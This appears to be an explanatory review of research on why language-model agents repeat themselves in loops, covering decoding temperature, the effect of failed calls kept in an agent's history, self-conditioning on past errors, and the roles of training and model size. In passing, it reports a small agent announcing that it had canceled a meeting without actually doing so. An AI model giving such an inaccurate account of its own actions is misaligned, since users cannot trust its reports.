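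L = −0.3 × log q₀ − 0.7 × (log q₁ + log q₂ + log q₃ + log q₄ + log q₅) ÷ 5

The probabilities must add up to 1, and the loss is lowest when q₀ is 0.30 and each of the others is 0.14. The student has correctly learned that 70% of steps make progress, but it splits that probability five ways. Greedy decoding therefore picks the cyclic step, and picks it again if the student's probabilities haven't changed.

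In general, if the data takes the cyclic step with probability p and the student can't distinguish n next steps, greedy decoding picks the cyclic step whenever

p > (1 − p) ÷ n

When p is 0.30, this happens if n is three or more. A model that can narrow the choice to two steps gives each a probability of 0.35 and moves on, though it picks the wrong one half the time. A model that always recognizes the correct step gives it a probability of 0.70.

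This could explain why larger models loop less, if they can distinguish more situations. It also suggests that a small improvement in ability could end a loop at a given point, after which further improvement would make no difference there. The overall loop rate could still decline gradually, because a long response contains many decisions of varying difficulty.

### The star-graph experiment

To test this explanation, the team trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to navigate a star-shaped graph. A start point leads to a central point, from which five separate paths extend. The model receives the list of connections in scrambled order and has to write a walk from the start to a goal at the end of one path. At every point, the training walks move toward the goal with probability 0.7 and jump back to the start with probability 0.3.

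The only hard decision is choosing a path at the center, because the model has to work out which path ends at the goal. Every other point has only one connection leading onward. Jumping back to the start point is easy because the prompt names it.

With long paths, a 12-layer transformer with 85 million parameters gave the five paths roughly equal probabilities. With greedy decoding, it went back and forth between the start and the center before taking an effectively random path, whereas a perfect learner would go straight to the goal. With shorter paths, the same model found the goal almost every time and looped little.

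The team then trained three sizes of transformer on the same task with short paths:

| Transformer | Parameters | Average returns from center to start, greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 7.1 million | 53.0 |
| 2 layers | 14.2 million | 10.4 |
| 12 layers | 85 million | 0 |

This is the clearest evidence that a larger model can loop less because of its capacity, since the task, data and training settings were the same. At the center, the smaller models also gave the jump back a higher probability than the 0.30 it had in the training walks. With each walk weighted equally, the average was 0.53 for the 1-layer model and 0.36 for the 2-layer model.

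However, the models differ in depth as well as parameter count, and some calculations may need several layers, so a model with one very wide layer might still loop. Sufficient capacity also doesn't always prevent looping. In the experiment with long paths, the 85-million-parameter model was large enough to represent the solution but didn't learn it during training, so it looped.

These numbers come from the October 2026 revision of the study. For that revision, the team retrained the transformers after finding an error in its handling of padding, the filler that makes training sequences equally long. The main conclusions didn't change, and the error didn't affect the AIME results.

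### Small errors that recur

Loops can also occur when no step is hard to learn. In another version of the task, each training walk follows one of the five paths at random. If it reaches the wrong end, it returns to the start and again follows one of the five at random. A perfect learner would give each path a probability of 0.20 every time. The trained transformer gave a probability of about 0.21 to the path it took most often.

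This tiny error would hardly matter with sampling, but greedy decoding always takes the most probable path. The model's errors also tend to be similar each time it reaches the center, so the same path is usually slightly more probable than the others, and the model repeatedly follows it to the same wrong end.

OpenThinker3-1.5B made a mistake in an equation while solving an AIME problem about numbers divisible by 22. It reached a contradiction and started over, then made the same mistake several more times. When QwQ-32B continued from the first contradiction, it found the mistake immediately in all five attempts.

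The larger model, QwQ-32B, did worse from a later point in the same response, where the student had begun repeating a few sums. All five of its greedy continuations got stuck in the same loop. A larger model can thus avoid a loop if it takes over early enough but fall into it once the text contains many repeats. One likely reason is that models tend to copy what is already in their context, including an agent's earlier actions.

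### What temperature changes

Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For the student in the example above, this gives:

| Temperature | Cyclic step | Each of the five next steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10% |
| 1 | 30% | 14% |

The student stays in the loop forever at temperature 0, but it leaves after about ten tries on average at 0.2 and after one or two at 1. A higher temperature doesn't help it choose the correct next step, which is still one of five equally likely options, so it sometimes takes a wrong step where it would otherwise have looped.

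In the star-graph task, when the training walks included some exploration of wrong paths, the model's walks at temperature 1 averaged 105.5 steps, compared with 24.8 for a perfect learner. Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature a stopgap and suggest changing the training instead.

Liquid AI's results support this view. After the company trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B against loops, the share of the model's responses that looped under greedy decoding fell from 22.9% to 1%. Before this training, the company's own 2.6B model scored better at higher temperatures because it looped less. Afterward, both models scored best at temperatures near zero and worse near 1. Much of the earlier benefit of randomness apparently came from preventing loops.

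Randomness also becomes less effective once a loop has started. In two looping responses from OpenThinker3-1.5B, the probability of the most likely next token rose toward 1 as the repetition continued, leaving almost no probability for other tokens at any ordinary temperature. Duan and colleagues found that number loops persisted even at temperature 1.

### From repeated text to repeated actions

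The environment's reply to an agent's action can break a loop by showing that the action failed or by giving the model the information it lacked. An agent loops only if it chooses the same action again despite the reply.

The errors-in-learning explanation could still apply when the reply gives the agent no new information, as when an agent walks into a wall and sees the same picture again. Repeating a familiar action may be easy, while the agent can't tell which of several other actions would help. But the simplest version of the explanation doesn't fit the Grid experiment by Luo and colleagues, in which Qwen2.5-7B often failed to use information that was present in its internal activity.

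Temperature also affects the two kinds of loops differently. In the Jais family, the instruction-tuned 7B model's rate of text loops fell from 18.8% at temperature 0.1 to 7.7% at 0.6. In Chen and colleagues' CodeGym runs, a higher temperature didn't reduce Qwen3-8B's loop rate. Many of those loops occurred because records of earlier calls were missing, and more random sampling can't restore those records.

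*Jais 3* points out that one model call stuck in a text loop can stall an agent's whole task. But an agent stuck in its reasoning never issues the next action, so neither the Loop Ratio nor the loop rate counts this failure. The decline in text loops with size therefore can't directly explain the lower Loop Ratios in *TIDE*. If small models get stuck in their reasoning more often, these action-based measures may understate how much more often they fail by repeating themselves than large models do.

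## Experiments on how past actions invite repetition

Language models learn to continue a text in keeping with what it already contains. An agent's history contains its own earlier actions, so a failed call in that history could make the same call more likely. Several teams have tested this by changing the history a model sees. Larger models copied specific earlier actions less than smaller ones did, but they were at least as prone to make new mistakes after seeing old ones.

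### The probability of repeating a failed call

Most agent harnesses record a failed tool call together with its error message, so that the model can avoid the same mistake. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured whether this works in six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The calls came from a simulated office with twelve tools, for tasks such as looking up a contact or adding a calendar event. Gumaan put one mistake into each correct call, for example by changing the tool name "find_contact" to "find_contacts", which doesn't exist. This gave all the models the same kinds of mistakes, whereas the larger models' own mistakes might have been rarer and harder to deal with.

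The models didn't write anything in this test. Gumaan calculated how probable the failed call was as the model's next output, first with the history from before the call and then with the call and its error message added. The corrective gain G is the resulting fall in the logarithm of that probability:

G = log P(call | history before the call) − log P(call | history with the call and the error)

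The gain is positive if the record of the failure makes a repeat less likely, as intended, and negative if it makes one more likely.

To find out why, Gumaan added a version of the history in which the tool's reply was neutral, such as "Call recorded." This splits the effect into a copying term, which comes from having the call in the history at all, and a meaning term, which comes from learning that it failed:

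Copying term = log P(call | history with the call and a neutral reply) − log P(call | history before the call)

Meaning term = log P(call | history with the call and the error) − log P(call | history with the call and a neutral reply)

The copying term and the meaning term add up to −G, where G is the corrective gain. They are measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. An increase of one nat multiplies a probability by e, or about 2.72. Suppose a call has a probability of 0.1% before the attempt, 1% after a neutral reply and 2% after an error message. The copying term is then log 10, or 2.3 nats, the meaning term is log 2, or 0.7 nats, and G is −3.0 nats.

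### Larger models copy less

The gain was negative for all six models, three of which belong to Hugging Face's SmolLM2 family. The last column gives the share of cases in which greedy decoding would repeat the failed call word for word after the error. Before the failure entered the history, this share was zero for every model.

| Model | Copying term (nats) | Meaning term (nats) | Exact repeats |
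|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 21.69 | 2.23 | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 16.08 | 2.54 | 41% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 11.67 | 2.24 | 27% |

The copying term falls by almost half from the smallest model to the largest, and the 95% confidence intervals of the three values don't overlap, so larger models in this range copy less. The meaning term hardly changes, which means they don't make better use of the error message.

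Even an increase of 11.67 nats multiplies a probability by about 117,000. This factor is large because it applies to a whole call of about 20 tokens, which had a tiny initial probability. Per token, the two terms together raised the probability by a factor of about 3.4 in the smallest SmolLM2 model and 2.0 in the largest.

Some of this copying is harmless, because a correct call shares most of its text with the failed one. The history raised the log-probability of the correct call by an average of 4.30 nats across the six models, but it raised that of the failed call by much more, 17.38 nats.

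The meaning term was positive here, whereas it would have been negative if the error message had discouraged a repeat. Gumaan suggests that the message invites more copying because it names the tool and the argument again. In a second test, the models had to repair short Python programs and received the Python interpreter's real output as the reply. The meaning term was slightly negative, at −0.67 nats for SmolLM2-360M, so the error discouraged a repeat. But the copying term was 71.02 nats, because a program is much longer than a tool call.

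Differences between families were as large as those between sizes. Under greedy decoding, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B never repeated the failed call exactly, Qwen2.5-0.5B did so in 3% of cases, and SmolLM2-1.7B, the largest of the four, did so in 27%.

### Why the trend cannot be extended

A line fitted to the corrective gain against the logarithm of the parameter count for all six models reaches zero at 37.6 billion parameters. This is weak evidence that models above that size no longer have the problem, because the largest model tested is 22 times smaller and leaving out one model at a time moves the crossing point anywhere from 20 to 79 billion. Gumaan gives the number mainly to warn against relying on it.

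The SmolLM2 models alone show how fragile the estimate is. Between 135 and 360 million parameters, the total effect shrinks by about 12 nats per tenfold increase in size. Between 360 million and 1.7 billion, it shrinks by only about 7 nats per tenfold increase. A line through the two larger models would reach zero near 170 billion parameters, but if the decline keeps slowing, the effect may never reach zero.

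The split into two terms is another reason for doubt. As long as the meaning term stays above 2 nats, the gain can reach zero only if the copying term becomes negative, which would mean that merely having written a call makes the model less likely to write it again. Otherwise, the error message would have to start discouraging repeats, and the three SmolLM2 models show no sign of this on tool calls. Even a gain of zero would be a poor result, because recording the failure would then make no difference.

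### Which changes to the history reduce repetition

If copying is the main cause, rewording the error message should have little effect on repetition, and removing the text of the call should have a large one. Gumaan tested this on SmolLM2-135M and Qwen2.5-0.5B. Each figure is the average change in the failed call's log-probability relative to the standard history, so a negative number means the model is less likely to repeat the call.

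| Change to the history | Effect (nats) |
|---|---|
| Shorter error message | −0.28 |
| Longer error message with a hint | −0.20 |
| Instruction not to repeat a failed call | +0.07 |
| Failure placed earlier in the history | −0.88 |
| Error message that quotes the failed call | +0.71 |
| Same call fails twice | +3.33 |
| Same call fails three times | +4.03 |
| Call replaced by a short description of the error | −16.37 |
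| Call replaced by "attempt 1 failed" | −18.62 |

The first three changes had no clear effect, since their confidence intervals include zero, even though the longer error message named the argument the model should have used. Quoting the failed call in the error message, as Python often does, made a repeat slightly more likely. Repeated failures added to the effect, which suggests that each failure in a loop can make the next more likely.

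Only removing the call's text made a large difference. The bare note "attempt 1 failed" worked at least as well as a description of the error, so the benefit came from removing the text, not from a better explanation. When the history recorded the failure of a different wrong call, the increase was 13.71 nats smaller than with the standard history. Most of the increase is therefore specific to the call the model saw and doesn't come from seeing just any failure.

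### When the agent makes its own mistakes

These measurements concern planted mistakes, but Gumaan also let Qwen2.5-0.5B act freely on 24 office tasks, with greedy decoding and up to six steps per task. The third column gives the share of failed actions that exactly repeated an earlier failed action. A run counts as ending in a loop if the agent used all its steps and repeated an action.

| Harness | Tasks solved | Repeated failures | Runs ending in a loop |
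|---|---|---|---|
| Standard history | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| With an instruction not to repeat | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Failed calls replaced by descriptions | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Failed calls deleted | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| Failed calls blocked | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Descriptions and blocking | 33% | 7% | 4% |

Deleting the failed step was by far the worst choice. It restores the history that led to the mistake, so greedy decoding repeats it. A share of 80% is close to the maximum, because the first failure in a run can't count as a repeat.

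The agent repeated itself far more without any record of its failure than with the standard record, so the record helped on balance despite the negative corrective gain. The planted mistakes were calls that greedy decoding would never have produced, so their probability could hardly fall, whereas an agent's own mistake was already its most probable action, and a record of the failure can make it less probable. The deleted-record probe on Qwen3-8B in CodeGym is consistent with this. A harness works best when it tells the model that something failed without showing it the exact call.

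With blocking, the harness lets the model write freely but stops it from completing any string that has already failed. In one task, the agent had to convert 88 kilometers to miles and save the answer. With the standard history, it wrote the same faulty file-saving call five times. With blocking, it kept the faulty call but added pieces of the error message as an extra argument, so it no longer repeated itself exactly but got no closer to a solution.

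The model solved no more tasks with any of the four harnesses that removed or blocked failed calls than with the standard one. The instruction not to repeat raised the number of solved tasks from 10 to 14 but had no clear effect on repetition, and Gumaan doesn't claim to know why it helped. Much of what went wrong was unrelated to loops. In 18% of its actions, the model wrote ordinary prose instead of a tool call, for instance announcing that it had canceled a meeting without canceling it. This test used only one model, so it doesn't show whether a model that copies less also loops less when it acts freely.

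### Errors that lead to more errors

Past errors can harm a model's later performance even when its next action has to be different from the last. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of 100 common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so it tests only whether a model can reliably carry out simple steps.

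The experiment covered Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, all without thinking mode. All but the smallest model in each family were almost perfect in the first turn, but the larger ones kept the running total correct for many more turns. Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs.

Small differences in accuracy matter a great deal over many steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake, its chance of completing T steps is pᵀ. The length at which it still has an even chance of success is

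H = log 0.5 ÷ log p

Raising p from 98% to 99% doubles this length from about 34 steps to 69. A larger model that is only slightly more accurate per step can therefore go much longer without an error.

Real models do worse than the formula predicts because their accuracy falls as the run goes on. One possible cause is the growing length of the history. Another is what Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more mistakes after seeing its own earlier ones. To separate the two, they replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so that a planted error didn't automatically make the next answer wrong.

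When the history contained no errors, larger models were more accurate at turn 100. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect, so increasing model size largely solved the problem of long histories. But accuracy fell in all of these models as the share of planted errors in the history rose.

The two best explanations for loops at different model sizes thus imply different effects of size. A larger model makes fewer mistakes, so it gets into a bad history later, but once it has one, its size doesn't protect it from looping.

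### Whether larger models are more prone to it

In the main text of the latest version of their paper, Sinha and colleagues conclude that scaling up a model doesn't reduce self-conditioning. In the caption of the figure with these results, they make the stronger claim that larger models are more prone to it. They say this may be because larger models are better at picking up patterns from their context, including a pattern of wrong answers.

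The stronger statement depends partly on how one measures the effect. Larger models start with higher accuracy, so they can lose more percentage points. A model that drops from 100% to 60% loses twice as many points as one that drops from 40% to 20%, but it loses a smaller proportion of its accuracy and is still right three times as often.

A similar question is whether one false statement in a long answer makes another more likely. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) checked the factual claims that Qwen3 models made and compared how often an unsupported claim followed another unsupported claim with how often it followed a supported one. The ratio of the first rate to the second rose steadily with model size. The second row of the table below can be derived from the other two.

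| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims after a supported claim | 74% | 29% |
| Unsupported claims after an unsupported claim | 80% | 50% |
| Ratio | 1.08 | 1.71 |

The small model's ratio can't exceed 1.35, because the model already makes an unsupported claim 74% of the time after a supported one, and no rate can exceed 100%. Odds don have this limit, and they show the same trend. One unsupported claim multiplies the odds of another by about 1.4 in the small model and 2.4 in the large one. Still, the large model made fewer unsupported claims after both supported and unsupported claims.

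The errors in these sequences also arose naturally rather than being planted, so some of the clustering may reflect difficult topics. Chakrabarti reduced this problem by using only answers with both kinds of claims, but one part of an answer can still be harder than another.

Models that were at or near the frontier in early 2026 also repeated planted mistakes. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put a wrong answer into a conversation, as either the model's own earlier reply or a suggestion from the user, and asked for a solution. For mathematics and coding, they used the model's own most common mistake. The performance of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding.

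In these conversations, nobody told the model that the answer was wrong, whereas an agent usually gets some reply from its environment. The result is therefore closest to cases where a tool's reply gives no hint of the mistake. In tests with small open models, performance fell by at least another 14% when the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five. Nam and colleagues reduced the damage by planting errors in the conversations used for reinforcement learning. When a conversation already contained mistakes, models trained this way performed 43% to 60% better than models given the same training without the planted errors.

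### What thinking mode changes

Thinking mode mattered much more than size in the running-total task. With thinking on, the Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same regardless of the share of planted errors, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues give two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to aim for a correct answer instead of a likely continuation. The harness also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model started each turn fresh, and its written reasoning didn't refer to its earlier answers.

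Prompting Gemma 3 models to reason step by step did not stop their accuracy from falling when errors were planted in a history that included such reasoning. This comparison changes several things at once, because the Gemma models had a different kind of training and also saw their old reasoning. Asking models to check their previous total before each answer helped the Gemma models early on, but the extra text soon filled their context window. The same request hardly improved the Qwen3 thinking models.

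A simpler remedy was to show the model only its most recent turns. Gemma 3 12B kept the total correct for longer as the number of turns shown shrank. This works here because the model needs only the latest total. An agent that has to remember which cupboards it has searched needs more of its history, and in CodeGym, losing old records caused more loops.

To see how often self-conditioning happens in agents, the team read annotated logs of failed runs from three benchmarks. They judged that about 48% of the failures in ALFWorld, 33% in WebShop and 20% in GAIA, a set of research questions, resembled it. One note on a WebShop run describes "an endless loop of query reformulation and paging through irrelevant results". The team searched for notes that mentioned repeated mistakes and admits that such judgments are subjective. The logs also can't show whether the earlier mistakes caused the later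 ones, which the running-total experiment was designed to test.

### Frequent actions and untried ones

Gumaan's largest model has 1.7 billion parameters, but Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*. They used a classic problem called the multi-armed bandit. The agent faces a set of colored buttons, each of which gives a random reward around its own fixed average. It has 50 presses to collect as much reward as possible, so it has to balance pressing the best button so far against trying others that might be better.

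To test for copying, the team wrote histories of random button presses and then repeated the last press up to 100 times. With ten buttons, the 2B model chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, although another button in the history had given a higher reward. The 27B model did so 14% of the time, slightly above the 10% expected from random choice. The team reports no figure for the 9B model, so the results don't show where between 2B and 27B the change happens.

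This is the clearest evidence that copying keeps declining as models grow beyond very small sizes. But the 27B model had a different weakness, which was that it stuck to the best button it had already tried and left others untested.

| Model | Share of 10 buttons tried in 50 presses |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 40% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 65% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 65% |

Larger models did better only up to 9B, and the models did nearly all their exploring in the first ten presses. Without written reasoning, all three models tried only about 25% of the buttons. With 20 buttons, the largest models tried 45% of them.

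These shares also depend on how the options are labeled. When the team used numbers instead of colors, the 27B model tried almost 90% of the options when there were ten and 60% when there were twenty. Changing the labels made as much difference as going from 2B to 27B.

The loop rate would miss most of this behavior. Each press returns a new random reward, so the observation changes even if the agent presses the same button 40 times. An agent that has settled on a mediocre option can therefore still have a low loop rate.

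Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the problem. Schmied and colleagues asked the 27B model to follow a standard rule, which gives each button a score:

Score = average reward so far + √(2 × log t ÷ n)

Here t is the number of presses so far and n is the number of times the agent has pressed that button. The second part favors buttons that the agent has rarely tried. It is infinite for untried buttons, so an agent following the rule tries every button once before repeating any. The model's calculations pointed to the right button 87% of the time. When they did, the model still chose the best button among those already tried in 58% of cases and the one with the highest score in only 21%.

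In one example, the model wrote that the untried buttons had infinite scores and that it would explore them later. It then pressed green, the better of the two buttons it had tried. Luo and colleagues found a similar gap between knowing and acting in Grid.

When the harness forced the agent to press every button once at the start, the 27B model did almost as well as the standard rule. It could choose sensibly among the buttons once it had tried them all, so its weakness was in exploring them. Reinforcement learning on bandit problems made the 2B model explore more and copy less. The share of buttons it tried rose by 12 percentage points, and after histories with up to ten repeats, it chose the most frequent button 35% of the time, down from 70%. It still tended to copy after many more repeats.

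### Noisy observations in the Lockbox

If an unchanging history sustains a loop, even false information might break the loop. Zenkri and Brock (2026) came across such an effect in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, using a mechanical puzzle called the Lockbox. Its four moving parts block one another in a hidden pattern, and the agent has 20 steps to free one of them.

In the first experiment, OpenAI's o1 controlled a robot arm. It solved the puzzle in 80% of trials whether it received camera images or an exact description of each part's position. It took up to 11 steps to reach that rate with ordinary color images and 15 with the exact description, even though it misread the outcome of about 22% of its actions with the images and 5% with the description. The difference in speed is uncertain because there were only ten trials of each kind.

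In a simulation with GPT-4o, the team then controlled the errors directly by having the program tell the agent, with a set probability, the opposite of what its action had done. The agent solved 23% of trials when the reports were accurate and about 66% when 40% were false. At still higher rates of false reports, the success rate fell.

Loops followed the opposite pattern. Zenkri and Brock counted a trial as containing an action loop if the same sequence of at least three actions occurred twice, whether or not the repeats were adjacent. About 80% of trials contained a loop when the reports were accurate, and the figure was about 26% lower when 40% of the reports were false. A likely reason is that a false report changes the history, whereas an accurate report that a blocked part hasn't moved shows the agent the same situation again and gives it no new reason to try something else.

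This doesn't show that fewer loops caused the greater success. Success could also have reduced the loops, because a solved trial ends early and leaves less room for a sequence to recur. With 30 trials at each noise level, the fall in loops is about as large as its margin of error, while the rise in success clearly exceeds its margin.

Random false reports are a poor remedy because they also hide real progress. Zenkri and Brock don't take the higher success rate as a sign of better reasoning. They tested only OpenAI models and didn't compare sizes, so their experiment can't show whether a larger model would need the false reports less.

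## Training and architecture as rival explanations

*TIDE* attributes the decline in looping to parameter count, on the view that more parameters give an agent more varied strategies. But the models in each of its five pairs differ in more than size.

| Pair | What changes besides size |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B | Version of Llama |
| GLM-4-9B-Chat and GLM-4-32B-0414 | Release of GLM-4 |
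| Mistral-7B-Instruct and Ministral-3-14B-Instruct | Generation and product line |
| Qwen3 4B and 30B-A3B, instruct | Architecture, from dense to mixture-of-experts |
| Qwen3 4B and 30B-A3B, thinking | Architecture, from dense to mixture-of-experts |

In the Llama, GLM and Mistral pairs, the larger model is also the newer one, so better training could explain why it loops less. The age gap is widest for Mistral, which first released its 7B model in 2023 and the Ministral 3 models at the end of 2025. This pair has the smallest increase in size but some of the largest reductions in looping, as one would expect if newer training caused much of the reduction.

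However, no single alternative explains the whole pattern. The Llama, GLM and Mistral pairs compare dense models, so the mixture-of-experts design can't explain why the Loop Ratio fell in 14 of their 15 comparisons. If both Qwen3 models came from the same release, newer training can't explain why the ratio fell in 8 of their 10 comparisons. Without a size effect, architecture and newer training would each have to reduce looping independently. That is possible, since developers intend both to improve their models, but it is a more complicated explanation.

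### Uncertainty about the Qwen3 models

Alibaba released two sets of Qwen3 models that *TIDE* could have used. The original Qwen3-4B is one model with a switch that turns thinking on or off, according to its model card. Later models, with "2507" in their names for July 2025, work in only one mode. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 never thinks, according to its model card, and *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 has no switch either. *Thinking at the Right Size* (2026) used the original 4B model and both July versions, and lists them as three separate models.

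The appendix of *TIDE* describes a single base model switched between modes, which fits the original release. But the tables list the models as Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the names of the July models without the date. If the team switched modes on one model, the two sets of results come from the same parameters and differ only in mode, whereas results from the July models would also differ in training.

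The choice of release can matter more than size. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives 2025 AIME scores for models in non-thinking mode. The original Qwen3-4B scored 19.1%, the original Qwen3-8B 20.9%, and the July release of the 4B model 47.4%. Doubling the size of the original model added about 2 percentage points, while updating the 4B model to the July release added about 28.

Agent skills also changed, though not always for the better. Qwen compares the two releases of the 30B-A3B model on simulated customer-service tasks, in which the agent talks to a customer and looks up or changes records. The success rate rose from 38.3% to 59.1% on shop tasks and from 18.0% to 40.0% on airline tasks, but fell from 18.4% to 12.3% on telecom tasks from a newer version of the benchmark. These rates don't measure how often either release looped.

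Decoding settings could also affect the Qwen3 results. *TIDE* used a temperature of 0.7 for every model and set no cutoff for unlikely tokens. Alibaba recommends such a cutoff both with and without thinking, and warns that greedy decoding in thinking mode can cause endless repetition. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, Alibaba's own tests without thinking also used a presence penalty, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared. The settings listed in *TIDE* include no such penalty. Omitting it would bias the comparison between sizes only if smaller models benefit more from it, which is plausible if they are more prone to repetition.

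### Reasoning at a fixed size

*TIDE* includes three comparisons in which model size stays the same and reasoning changes. Microsoft made Phi-4-reasoning by training its 14B model Phi-4 further, so the two differ in post-training. In each Qwen3 comparison, the two sides differ in mode and perhaps in training. Each cell gives the Loop Ratio in percent, first without reasoning and then with it. Bold marks a rise.

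| Model | BlocksWorld | FrozenLake | Sudoku | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 12.3 → 5.2 | 24.3 → 1.4 | 21.0 → 1.0 | **0.2 → 1.4** | **2.6 → 35.7** |
| Qwen3-4B | **15.8 → 28.5** | 32.0 → 9.8 | **22.5 → 34.3** | **0.3 → 4.4** | 36.7 → 4.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | **1.0 → 2.0** | 37.7 → 5.3 | 4.2 → 2.2 | **0.5 → 1.3** | 5.7 → 0.7 |

Reasoning training can change looping as much as model size does. Phi-4's rise of 33 points in WebShop is larger than any fall there from a smaller to a larger model. But the looping ratio fell in only 8 of 15 comparisons and rose in 7, whereas it fell in 22 of 25 comparisons between sizes. Reasoning training reduced looping in FrozenLake for all three models and increased it slightly in ALFWorld for all three. So post-training can clearly change how much a model loops, but reasoning training alone is unlikely to have produced the consistent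 trend with size.

The changes in looping don't match changes in task success either. In FrozenLake, Phi-4-reasoning looped far less than Phi-4 but solved slightly fewer tasks (62% compared with 66%). In WebShop, it looped about fourteen times as much but solved slightly more (22.6% compared with 18.8%). Judging by the efficiency scores, successful WebShop runs took about six turns with either model, so most of the extra loops were probably in failed runs.

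An agent can improve at a task while looping more. With thinking, Qwen3-4B's success rate in BlocksWorld rose from 40% to 77%, but its Loop Ratio almost doubled. With thinking, loops also seem to have made up most of the actions in its failed runs. They would account for about 67% of those actions, compared with about 19% without thinking, if all loops occurred in failed runs and those runs lasted the full 20 turns.

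Post-training also changed how Phi-4 responded to its own history. *TIDE* reran each agent with only the task and the current state in view, and compared the efficiency scores. In FrozenLake, removing the history barely changed Phi-4's score, from 50.8 to 50.2, but raised Phi-4-reasoning's from 48.8 to 70.7. Phi-4-reasoning's Loop Ratio with history was only 1.4%, so the history must have lowered its score mainly through something other than exact loops.

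One way that training could affect looping is by making a model more or less certain of its choices. *TIDE* measured this with entropy, which for possible choices with probabilities pᵢ is

H = −Σ pᵢ × log pᵢ

Entropy falls as a model becomes more confident, from 0.69 for two equally likely choices to 0.06 for a 99% to 1% split. It was lower in loops than elsewhere, and the team concluded that most loops stem from overconfidence. But looping could also cause the low entropy, since the probability of the next token rose as text loops continued in the AIME study. If overconfidence does cause loops, training matters, because developers can influence a model's confidence during training. For example, Alibaba kept entropy stable or let it rise while training its flagship Qwen3 models with reinforcement learning, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*.

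### Five versions of one 8B model

The effect of post-training is clearer in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, which start from the same model each time. Besides DeLoop, which targets loops directly and removed most of them, they tried more general training methods on Qwen3-8B. The results below are for CodeGym with compressed history. The table's last column estimates the loop rate if training had changed only the length of the runs, assuming each step has the same chance of a loop as in the original model.

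| Training of Qwen3-8B | Loop rate | Task success | Steps per task | Loop rate expected from length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 | 57% |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward for matching the correct action | 52.7% | 25.0% | 14.2 | 55% |
| Imitation of runs with full history | 43.7% | 26.3% | 11.5 | 48% |
| Imitation of solved runs | 42.7% | 21.3% | 10.6 | 45% |
| Preference training on pairs ranked by task success | 34.7% | 25.7% | 11.0 | 46% |

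Reinforcement learning made little difference to the 8B model's loop rate, but the other three methods brought it close to or below the rates of larger models without the extra training, which were 42.9% for Qwen3-14B and 38.5% for Qwen3-32B. Two models with such loop rates could therefore differ in size, training or both.

Shorter runs explain most of the reduction in looping from the two imitation methods. Only preference training brought the loop rate well below the level expected from run length. Run length explains little of the differences between the 8B model and the larger ones.

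General training reduced the 8B model's looping but didn't make it much better at the tasks. It solved 21% to 26% of them, compared with 45% for the 14B model and 38% for the 32B. A larger size came with both fewer loops and more solved tasks.

### How Qwen3's training depends on size

The comparison of Qwen3-8B, 14B and 32B is cleaner than any pair in *TIDE* because all three are dense models from one generation. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes the same initial training for the whole family, on about 36 trillion tokens. Post-training differs, though. Qwen3-32B and the flagship Qwen3-235B-A22B went through four stages:

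1. The model learns from long worked solutions to problems in mathematics, code, logic and science. Alibaba removed solutions that contained substantial repetition or obvious guesswork.
2. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers to 3,995 hard problems.
3. Further examples, some with reasoning and some without, teach the model to work in both modes.
4. More reinforcement learning covers over 20 kinds of tasks. For tool use, the model completes whole runs and receives feedback from real environments.

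Alibaba used distillation for the dense models from 0.6B to 14B and for Qwen3-30B-A3B. It first trained each small model on answers that larger models generated in thinking and non-thinking modes. The small model then generated its own answers, and training moved its next-token probabilities closer to those of a larger teacher model. The teacher was either Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B, so the CodeGym comparison may include a teacher and its own students.

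Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B share an architecture, initial training data and a post-training method. They also have similar depth, with 36 and 40 layers, whereas Qwen3-32B has 64. Comparing the 8B and 14B models is therefore the best test of size in agent runs so far. The 14B model had a clearly lower loop rate with compressed history but a slightly higher one with full history. Both training and size change from 14B to 32B, so either could explain the fall of about 7 points in the loop rate with full history.

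Later training stages can greatly change how a model of fixed size uses tools. Alibaba tested Qwen3-32B after each stage with thinking on. Between stages 2 and 4, its score on an internal test of stable tool use rose from 63.3 to 85.5, while its score on the 2024 AIME fell from 83.8% to 81.4%, so the gain doesn't reflect a general improvement in reasoning. Its score on BFCL, a public test of tool calls, rose only from 69.0 to 70.3.

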